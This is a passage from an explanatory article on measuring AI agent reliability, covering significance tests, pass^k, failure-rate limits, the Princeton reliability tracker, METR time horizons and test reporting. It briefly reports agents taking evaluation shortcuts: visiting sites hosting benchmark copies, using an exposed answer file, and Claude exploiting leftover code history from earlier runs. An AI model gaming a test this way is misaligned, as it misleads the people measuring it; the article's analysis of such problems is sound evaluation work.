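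The Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts partial changes, such as an improvement from zero successes to two, which McNemar's test does not count. It takes the change in the number of successes on each task, drops the tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and adds up the ranks of the tasks that improved. Suppose five tasks change by +1, +1, −1, +2 and +3. The three smallest changes share rank 2, and the others get ranks 4 and 5, so the improvements add up to 13 out of a possible 15. With only five tasks, a total that high could easily arise by chance.

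The first experiment tested whether removing randomness makes agents more reliable. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. Two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, improved by a net 20 and 19 tasks, while a small Qwen model lost 20. All three changes were significant, but no model became fully repeatable. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of single runs but had a pass^3 of 20.5%, so something outside the model, such as desktop timing, must still have varied.

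Next, they changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock, none of which affects the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a statistically significant net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5's net loss of 10 and Kimi K2.5's net loss of one were not significant. The altered condition reused one of the three ordinary runs, so the test may understate the effect.

The largest improvements came from clearer instructions. The table shows pass^3 for the original requests, for clarified requests, and for agents that could retry up to five times after a failure.

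| Model | Original | Clarified | Retry, told only that it failed | Retry, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

The two tests give different results for some of the gains from clarification. The number of tasks Kimi solved in all three runs rose by a net nine, which isn't significant, but the Wilcoxon test found a significant rise in its number of successes per task. For Claude, the net gain of 22 tasks solved in all three runs was significant, but the rise in successes per task was not. Kimi moved closer to reliable success on many tasks, whereas Claude mostly became fully reliable on tasks it could already do nearly every time.

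These gains partly reflect faults in the benchmark. GPT-5 wrote the clarified requests after reading the grading code. One original task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its faulty grader accepts only three, so an agent that correctly found five would fail. The clarified request asks for three. The feedback after a failed attempt also draws on what the grader expects, and in one case it named the exact system setting to change, which real users rarely know.

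In the last experiment, the agent received a plan based on its earlier runs of the same task. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% after two rounds, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% and then rose to 66.2%. Because the plans came from runs of the test tasks, GPT-5's gain may not carry over to new tasks.

The study makes about two dozen comparisons and tests most of them in two ways. At the 5% level, a couple of significant results would be likely even if there were no real differences. The gains from clarification and feedback are too large and consistent to be explained by chance, but a single modest result, such as Claude's loss under new wallpaper, is worth testing again.

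### How many runs can rule out a rare failure?

An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs may still fail often. If its true failure rate were 45%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of succeeding five times in a row, and a higher failure rate would make that less likely. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 45%.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of f that solves (1 − f)^n = 0.05. For large n, this is about 3/n.

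| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tester who expects to see one failure needs about 473 runs to support a 1% limit on the failure rate, instead of the 300 needed with no failures.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how much damage the failures do. If an airline's agent gets 1,000 requests a month for forbidden cancellations, it could still make ten wrongful refunds, which would cost $5,000 at the earlier figure of $500 each.

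These limits apply only to what the runs sampled. If all 300 runs repeat Emma Kim's request to cancel reservation EHGLP3, the 1% limit applies only to that request. Suppose 10% of customers who make forbidden cancellation requests claim that someone approved the refund by phone, and the agent always gives in to them but handles the other requests perfectly. Repeating Emma Kim's task 300 times would never reveal this failure, but 300 different tasks drawn at random from real forbidden requests would include about 30 such claims.

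Suppose an agent passes each of 60 different tasks in all five runs, again making 300 runs without a failure. If failures occur at random across tasks and runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. But if each task either always fails or never does, the repeats add no evidence, and the 60 tasks give a limit of about 5%. The tester usually doesn't know which is true, so 5% is the safer claim.

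Copies of a task that differ only in names and dates will probably share the same weakness, so a tester should count them as one task when calculating the limit. Tasks that differ in the rule involved, the customer's argument and the state of the booking provide much stronger evidence.

### Dividing runs between scenario classes

Testers who can't afford to run a whole benchmark often run part of it, and which tasks they choose matters as much as how many. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to see when a subset would lead to the same choice between two agents as the full set. Huang counted a subset as large enough if it led to the wrong choice at most 5% of the time, covered every group of tasks in proportion, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided.

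On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough to decide which agent scores higher. On the τ-bench records, 25% were enough, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on the smaller SWE-bench Lite even 95% wasn't enough. Deciding whether one agent led by more than 10 points needed only 35% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite. These results are for choosing between agents on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't show how many tasks it takes to predict performance on new ones.

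In the τ-bench records, running the cheapest tasks first saved money but led to several wrong choices. The cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for 11.5% of the cost, but it never covered the airline, retail and telecom groups in the right proportions.

An airline that wants a separate score for each scenario class, with a margin of ±10 points, needs about 70 tasks per class if it runs each task once, or 58 if it runs each five times, assuming the variances from the 87-task example. A margin of ±5 points requires four times as many tasks. The 50 ambiguous tasks in CAR-bench give a margin of about ±14 points for a score near 50%. A class that is rare among customers needs as many tasks as a common one.

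Sometimes the airline mainly wants one overall figure. Take agent A from the earlier cost example, which succeeds on 98% of ordinary requests and 40% of edge cases, with edge cases again making up 5% of the traffic. If each run uses a different task, the variance of the weighted average is

Σ w_c² × s_c(1 − s_c) / n_c

where n_c is the number of runs in class c. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when n_c is proportional to w_c × √(s_c(1 − s_c)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. It gives more runs to classes that are common and to classes whose results are hard to predict. Here the two products are 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.133 and 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.024, so edge cases should get about 16% of the runs.

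If the airline wants to estimate the cost of failures instead, it multiplies each product by the cost of a failure in that class. With the earlier costs of $5 and $500, the products become 0.67 and 12.2, so edge cases should get about 95% of the runs. The table compares four ways to divide 1,000 runs.

| Share given to edge cases | Standard error of the success rate | Standard error of the cost per 1,000 requests |
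|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in real traffic | 0.55 points | $1,730 |
| 16%, best for the success rate | 0.50 points | $980 |
| 50% | 0.60 points | $550 |
| 95%, best for the cost | 1.9 points | $410 |

Splitting the runs evenly between ordinary requests and edge cases is a sensible compromise. It estimates the success rate almost as precisely as any split could, and the cost three times as precisely as a sample that mirrors real traffic. Giving edge cases 95% of the runs would improve the cost estimate further, but it would leave only about 50 ordinary requests, too few to notice if the agent started failing on 3% of that kind.

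The calculation requires success rates that the airline doesn't know before the test. Huang makes the same point about Neyman allocation, which in a live test needs a pilot or past records to supply the variances. But if an agent passes all 20 runs of a small pilot in one class, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula assigns that class no further runs. It is safer to use the upper limit on the failure rate, which is 14% after 20 runs without a failure, and to set a minimum number of tasks for every class in which a failure would be expensive.

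## Do agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

An agent that succeeds in every run of every task is both fully capable and perfectly consistent. Short of that, a new agent may solve more tasks than an old one without being any better at repeating its successes, coping with changed conditions or recognising its own failures.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that passed the Amazon audit. They ran each task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and their data. After each run, the agent stated how confident it was that it had succeeded.

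The study's overall reliability score is the average of three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Consistency combines how well repeated runs agree in their results, in their actions, and in the time, money and tokens they use.
- Robustness is the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, with a maximum of 1.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0 (the Brier score). An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task, and one that is 60% confident and fails loses 0.36.

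Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases while reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA.

The components of reliability changed differently as agents became more capable. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action in each run but varied the order, and their token use was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

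Newer models' stated confidence is also more accurate on average, but it doesn't necessarily distinguish their successes from their failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence. Its confidence is right on average, but an airline couldn't use it to decide which cases to send to staff. Newer models' confidence distinguished successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse.

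Safety improved most clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of their remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. A language model judged the violations, so the violation figures are less certain than the success rates.

### What the individual scores show

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live results page, still covered the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker includes no GPT-6 models. All the new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

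The tracker's leaderboard gives reason to doubt the overall score, though not all of the findings behind it. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so reliability and accuracy rise together. The table compares the least and most accurate agents to show how much they rise together.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
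| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Even the weakest agent scored 0.92 on robustness, which left almost no room for improvement. That alone makes the overall reliability score rise slowly. About four-fifths of the rise comes from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so it looks more reliable whenever it solves more tasks. These problems make it hard to conclude much from a graph in which accuracy rises steeply and the reliability score doesn't.

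The separate measures are more informative. The most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time, but in a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, it had only a 54% chance of having been more confident about the success, compared with 50% for random guessing. If it had stated 80% confidence on every task, its predictability score would have been 0.84, higher than the 0.81 it got by judging each task.

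Reworded requests are another persistent weakness. The 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their usual success rate when requests were reworded, whereas 12 of them kept at least 95% when tools failed. The most accurate agent kept 90% on reworded requests, and three agents with much lower success rates kept more.

The results for repeatability are more encouraging. The next table shows how often two runs of the same task would end differently, based on the tracker's scores for consistent results and corrected for the small number of runs.

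| Success rate | Number of agents | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 28% to 71% | 10 | 20% |
| 17% | 1 | 13% |

Within the middle group, more accurate agents were not visibly more consistent. Two agents that succeeded about 28% of the time were as consistent as two that succeeded 67% and 71% of the time. But the four most accurate agents were inconsistent half as often as the middle group and failed less than half as often (22% of runs compared with 50%). On this measure, reliability has improved roughly as much as accuracy among the best agents.

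### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

One could argue that developers should simply make agents more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent with 100% accuracy always succeeds and can truthfully report complete confidence every time, so a separate reliability score would add no information.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at the limit of perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve, so scores are likely to stay well below 100%. At those scores, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are.

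As an agent's average success rate rises, the maximum possible disagreement between its runs increases until the rate reaches 50%, then decreases. If the average success rate is a, two runs of the same task can disagree at most 2a(1 − a) of the time. This maximum occurs when every task has the same success rate. The minimum is zero at any average success rate, and occurs when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

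| Average success rate | Two runs can disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% to 50% of the time |
| 80% | 0% to 32% |
| 95% | 0% to 9.5% |
| 99% | 0% to 2% |

When an agent succeeds 99% of the time, measuring its consistency adds little, but its consistency is almost impossible to infer from a success rate of 50%. Princeton's leaderboard includes two agents with success rates of 50% and 53%. Two runs of the same task would have different outcomes about 28% of the time for the first agent and 17% for the second. Among the three agents with success rates between 79% and 80%, the figure ranges only from about 8% to 12%.

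A score near 100% would show that an agent is reliable only under the conditions tested. An agent could pass every task as written and still fail when a customer phrases the request differently. A small number of tasks also leaves more uncertainty. An agent that passed all 26 τ-bench tasks in all five runs might still fail on as many as 11% of similar tasks, according to the method described earlier for ruling out rare failures. For comparison, the US aviation regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

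They also consider the complaint that reliability isn't always desirable, for example in brainstorming, where users want different ideas each time. They answer that testers can reweight or leave out any part of the score, which means no single reliability score suits every use.

### Limits of the Princeton study

GAIA and τ-bench cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and earlier examples show how much a scaffold can change an agent's average performance and its repeatability.

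The temperature settings may have made progress in consistency look slower than it was. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran at their defaults. Many newer models are reasoning models, so some of the older agents ran without random sampling while newer ones ran with it. The effect may be small, since temperature 0 didn't make agents more consistent in the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues.

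An audit for the final version found other problems. The scaffold gave agents access to a file containing the GAIA answers, and it made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Many agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers fixed these faults, along with an error in the preprint that gave every task with mixed results a consistency score of zero. Conclusions drawn from the preprint may therefore overstate how inconsistent agents are.

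### Longer tasks

People usually give more capable agents longer jobs, which leave more time for something to go wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested this with 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, sorted into four groups by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

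The table shows pass@1 for five of the models with the simpler scaffold, and the average for all ten.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
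| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Scores on short tasks did not predict scores on the longest ones well. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about one point apart on short tasks but 20 points apart on tasks of more than two hours. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on short tasks but well below MiniMax and DeepSeek on the longest. Still, the four best models on short tasks were also the four best on the longest, so capability did carry over to some extent.

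The type of work mattered more than its length. On a measure that gives partial credit, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a coding task of the same length. The test software also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which may have cut off some long tasks the agent would have finished.

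Khanal and colleagues call these results a decline in reliability, but pass@1 is an average success rate. It would fall in the same way if agents always failed on certain long tasks and always succeeded on the others. To show that long tasks make success harder to repeat, Khanal and colleagues would need to compare pass@1 with pass^3 at each length.

They also claim that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failing. By their reasoning, a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, so Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones. It succeeded on only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. Across all ten, the average predicted success rate was 34%, and the average observed rate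 was 50.5%.

Their explanation is that an agent which makes one error is likely to make more, but this would raise the success rate rather than lower it. Suppose a task has ten steps and each fails 5% of the time. If failures are independent, the agent completes all ten steps in 60% of runs. If failures always occur together, it completes them in 95% of runs, because all the errors fall in the same 5%. Agents may well fail to recover from early mistakes, but under the formula any mistake already makes the run fail.

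### Does greater variance mark a stronger model?

Khanal and colleagues' most surprising claim is that a high "variance amplification factor" is a sign of capability, and they advise developers to prefer models that have one. This factor is the variance of results on the two longer groups of tasks divided by the variance on the two shorter groups. Their evidence is that the four strongest models have factors of at least 2.37, while the other six have factors of at most 1.26.

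The success rates alone predict this pattern, since the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93.3% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones, so the expected variances are 0.933 × 0.067 = 0.063 and 0.832 × 0.168 = 0.140. Their ratio is about 2.2, compared with the reported factor of 2.49. The table shows the same comparison for every model.

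| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Reported factor | Expected from success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
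| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All ten expected values fall within the study's 95% confidence intervals, so the factor adds little or no information beyond the two success rates. A model whose success rate falls from 93% to 83% moves closer to 50%, where variance is highest, while one whose rate falls from 32% to 14% moves further away.

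Preferring agents with a high factor would also count against a nearly perfect one. An agent that succeeded on 99% of tasks at every length would have a factor of 1, far below MiniMax's 2.60, because its success rate wouldn't fall as tasks got longer.

The study has a similar problem with "meltdowns", in which an agent supposedly stops working coherently. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the strongest models, had the highest rates on the longest tasks, at 19% and 13%. But the detector measures the variety of tools an agent uses over five calls, and its threshold requires at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests would meet that threshold while working sensibly. The detector would also miss an agent stuck repeating the same call.

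### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The stricter 80% horizon requires an 80% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take, and the agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t. The curve can be written as

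p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of 2 hours 17 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. For both models, requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the horizon by a factor of about five.

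Stricter standards would shorten the time horizon much further. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.81, and the same curve predicts 99% success on tasks of about half a minute, though this is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

A 50% horizon measures average success across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on these tasks was therefore about 33%, compared with less than 2% if every run had had a 50% chance of success. An 80% horizon uses a higher average success rate, but it doesn't measure repeatability either.

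METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. This is good evidence that more capable agents succeed more reliably on tasks of a fixed length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. If its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, it would succeed about 94% of the time on 25-minute tasks, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Users may not notice the improvement if they respond by giving the agent 12-hour tasks, which it will fail half the time.

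The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks, though the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

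The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that different ways of handling the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

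The 80% horizon can also exaggerate small differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so a small difference in ability could have changed it greatly.

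Agents appear much less reliable in everyday work than in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from the same models' scores on a general capability index. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work at Google. Naam's figures imply that the workplace horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

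These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam discusses the criticism that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of requests are impossible whatever their length, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% of them to reach 50%. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. METR's tasks avoid this problem because they are self-contained and clearly specified, but that also makes them mostly happy paths.

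## How should the results be reported?

People read a test report to make decisions, such as whether to let an agent cancel bookings without staff approval. They need to know how well the agent did in each kind of situation, how certain the figures are, and which situations nobody tested.

### A sample report

All the figures in this example are invented. An airline has run its agent five times on each of 240 tasks. A failure is serious if the agent pays a refund the customer isn't owed or cancels the wrong booking.

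| Scenario class | Tasks × runs | Pass@1 (95% interval) | Pass^3 | Tasks solved always / sometimes / never | Failed runs | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 × 5 | 92% (87–97%) | 85% | 48 / 10 / 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Must refuse | 60 × 5 | 86% (79–92%) | 74% | 40 / 17 / 3 | 43 | 31 |
| Missing information | 60 × 5 | 65% (55–74%) | 48% | 24 / 26 / 10 | 106 | 38 |
| Tool fails | 60 × 5 | 91% (85–96%) | 82% | 45 / 13 / 2 | 28 | 2 |

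These classes make up 90%, 5%, 4% and 1% of the airline's real requests. With those weights, pass@1 is 91%, and the agent would make about 13 serious mistakes per 1,000 requests. Three-quarters of those mistakes would come from the 9% of requests that the agent must refuse or that lack information.

The table includes the number of tasks so that readers don't take 300 runs for 300 different situations. The agent scored five points higher on handling broken tools than on refusing, but the intervals show that this gap could easily be luck. Pass^3 and the task counts separate what the agent can't do from what it does inconsistently. The severity column shows that most failures on must-refuse tasks cost the airline money, while most on missing-information tasks don't.

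The rest of the page covers how the airline ran the test.

| Item | Sample entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Staff must approve cancellations. The airline allowed wrongful refunds in at most 2% of must-refuse runs, and the agent made them in 10%. | A 91% success rate means the agent is ready. |
| Agent | Model version of 14 October, scaffold 3.2, the temperature used for customers, at most 40 steps | The score belongs to the model alone, or to the next version too. |
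| Dates | 2–6 November 2026 | The hosted model still behaves the same way. |
| Number of runs | Five per task, chosen on 28 October | The tester may have stopped when the score looked good. |
| Retries | None | The agent needed several attempts to reach this score. |
| Outages | 12 runs, all with missing information. The table counts them as failures. Without them, 67% of runs in that class succeeded. | All the failures were the agent's fault. |
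| Exclusions | Two tasks, dropped before testing because the policy doesn't settle them | The tester dropped tasks the agent failed. |
| Grader checks | Staff regraded 100 runs and agreed with 97 verdicts. An agent that does nothing scored 0% in every class. | Every pass was a good run. |
| Cost | $0.40 per run, $480 in total, $0.48 per success | Agents with equal scores are equally good value. |
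| Not tested | Phone calls, other languages, group bookings, deliberate attacks | The agent can handle whatever the table omits. |

### Best runs and retries

A tester who repeats a whole benchmark should publish the average and the range. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical of the coding agents discussed earlier, the best of ten evaluations will on average be 2.3 points above the mean, so a company that published only its best score could report an improvement without having changed its agent. If the tester adds runs after seeing the first results, the report should include all the runs and mention the change of plan.

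Scores that allow retries need a clear label too. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about OpenAI's model, reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Giving both figures is good practice, but neither is pass^4, the share of tasks the model would solve on all four attempts. If 88.0% is its average success rate, pass^4 must be between about 54% and 84%.

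A report should also state what information the agent had when it retried a task after a failure, because seeing traces of its earlier work makes the task easier. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes left by previous runs.

### When runs don't finish

Before their main study of long tasks, Khanal and colleagues tested their software on 12 models and 19 tasks. Three models were on free accounts with a daily limit on requests. They finished the short tasks but hit the limit before they reached the long ones. Agents generally do better on short tasks, so the missing long tasks inflated apparent pass@1 by up to 15%.

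The ten models in the main study averaged 59.7% success across all four task lengths, but 68.1% on the two shorter groups. A tester who lost all the longer tasks and averaged the rest would make an error this large, overstating success by about eight percentage points, or 14% in relative terms. Running the tasks in random order would prevent most of this error, because an interruption would then affect short and long tasks about equally.

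A report should also account for every planned run. Khanal and colleagues write that they removed 46 runs that failed because of quotas, leaving 1,322 across nine models. But nine models doing 19 tasks three times with each of two scaffolds would make only 1,026 runs. In the main study, they planned 23,760 runs and completed 23,392 "after deduplication", which doesn't clearly explain what happened to the other 368. A table of planned and completed runs for each model and task length would clear this up.

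Khanal and colleagues argue that a model which can't finish a benchmark because of quotas or outages is itself unreliable. This is reasonable if customers would have the same problem. However, an airline that pays for access wouldn't run into the quota on a tester's free account. An outage of the service the airline will use should count against the agent.

Leaving out interrupted runs can bias the score, because long runs are more likely to be interrupted by an outage and are often harder. It is therefore best to publish the score with and without the interrupted runs, as the sample report does. A tester who reruns interrupted tasks should use the error logs to choose which ones, without looking at how well the agent was doing.

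### When another model answers

Claude Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and they sometimes block harmless benchmark tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the problems this caused for testers of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. The Claude Code scaffold recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

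When substitute models help with some tasks, how those tasks are scored can matter as much as a new model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with substitutes allowed, and 79.0% when every task they helped with counts as a failure. Substitutes helped on 23 of 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of those succeeded. The higher score is right for a customer who will have the same substitutes, and the lower one is closer to what Fable achieves by itself.

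Some testers leave such tasks out. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, it noted that Fable's leaderboard result excludes nine tasks that used a substitute, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but readers need to know that the two scores may cover different tasks.

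### A record of what the test covered

A table with separate scenario classes can still hide gaps. Suppose the airline's agent can also change flights and pay compensation. This invented table divides the sample report's tasks by action.

| Scenario class | Cancel | Change flight | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Must refuse | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Missing information | 35 | 20 | 5 |
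| Tool fails | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The agent's 86% on must-refuse tasks might seem to apply to unjustified compensation claims, but nobody tested any.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes including a coverage record of this kind in a standard report on each agent a bank uses. The record would list the grading methods and the operating conditions, actions, possible consequences and safeguards that the test covered, and flag the gaps. The paper also suggests scenarios that the airline's four classes leave out, such as outdated data, slow handovers to staff and instructions hidden in outside documents.

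The proposed report claims only that the agent is reliable at a stated degree of independence, in a stated setting, and with certain permitted actions and controls. It also lists the uses the claim doesn't cover and the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model. In one example, an agent reviews bank alerts about possible money laundering. The claim doesn't cover sanctions evasion or other countries, and it is valid for at most a month.

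Each entry would also have a label giving its source: a measurement, the software's settings, a document or a named person's word. For example, the airline's policy document might say that the agent can't refund more than $500, while the refund tool accepts any amount. If the limit were labelled "from a document", readers would know that nobody had tested it.

Hsu and colleagues want institutions to set minimum results before the test. Failing a safety requirement, such as the airline's 2% limit on wrongful refunds, would block the claim however high the average was. The airline should also decide in advance whether the estimate or the whole confidence interval must be within the limit, because an agent can meet it by luck in a small test.

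The proposal is a working draft and does not yet show that two banks would describe the same agent in the same way. It also does not specify how many times to repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies or its errors could be costly.

### Capability and regression suites

Anthropic advises developers to keep two sets of tasks. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so that developers can measure improvement. A regression suite contains tasks the agent should already handle, and the pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once an agent does well on a capability task, developers can move that task to the regression suite. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs separate capability and regression suites. Both suites need edge cases as well as ordinary tasks.

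A report should give the capability and regression scores separately and mention any tasks that have moved between the suites. Suppose a capability suite has 20 tasks, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time on eight of them and 20% of the time on the other twelve. The capability score is 50%. If the developer moves the eight easier tasks to the regression suite, the capability score drops to 20%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

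Some tasks will also graduate to the regression suite by luck. If a task has to pass five times in a row, one with a success rate of 80% has a 33% chance of qualifying. It will then fail occasionally in the suite, which could look like a new fault. Even a good suite produces false alarms. With 50 tasks that each succeed 99% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one fails in any given run. It makes sense to rerun a failed task several times before looking for a cause.

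### What developers and leaderboards publish

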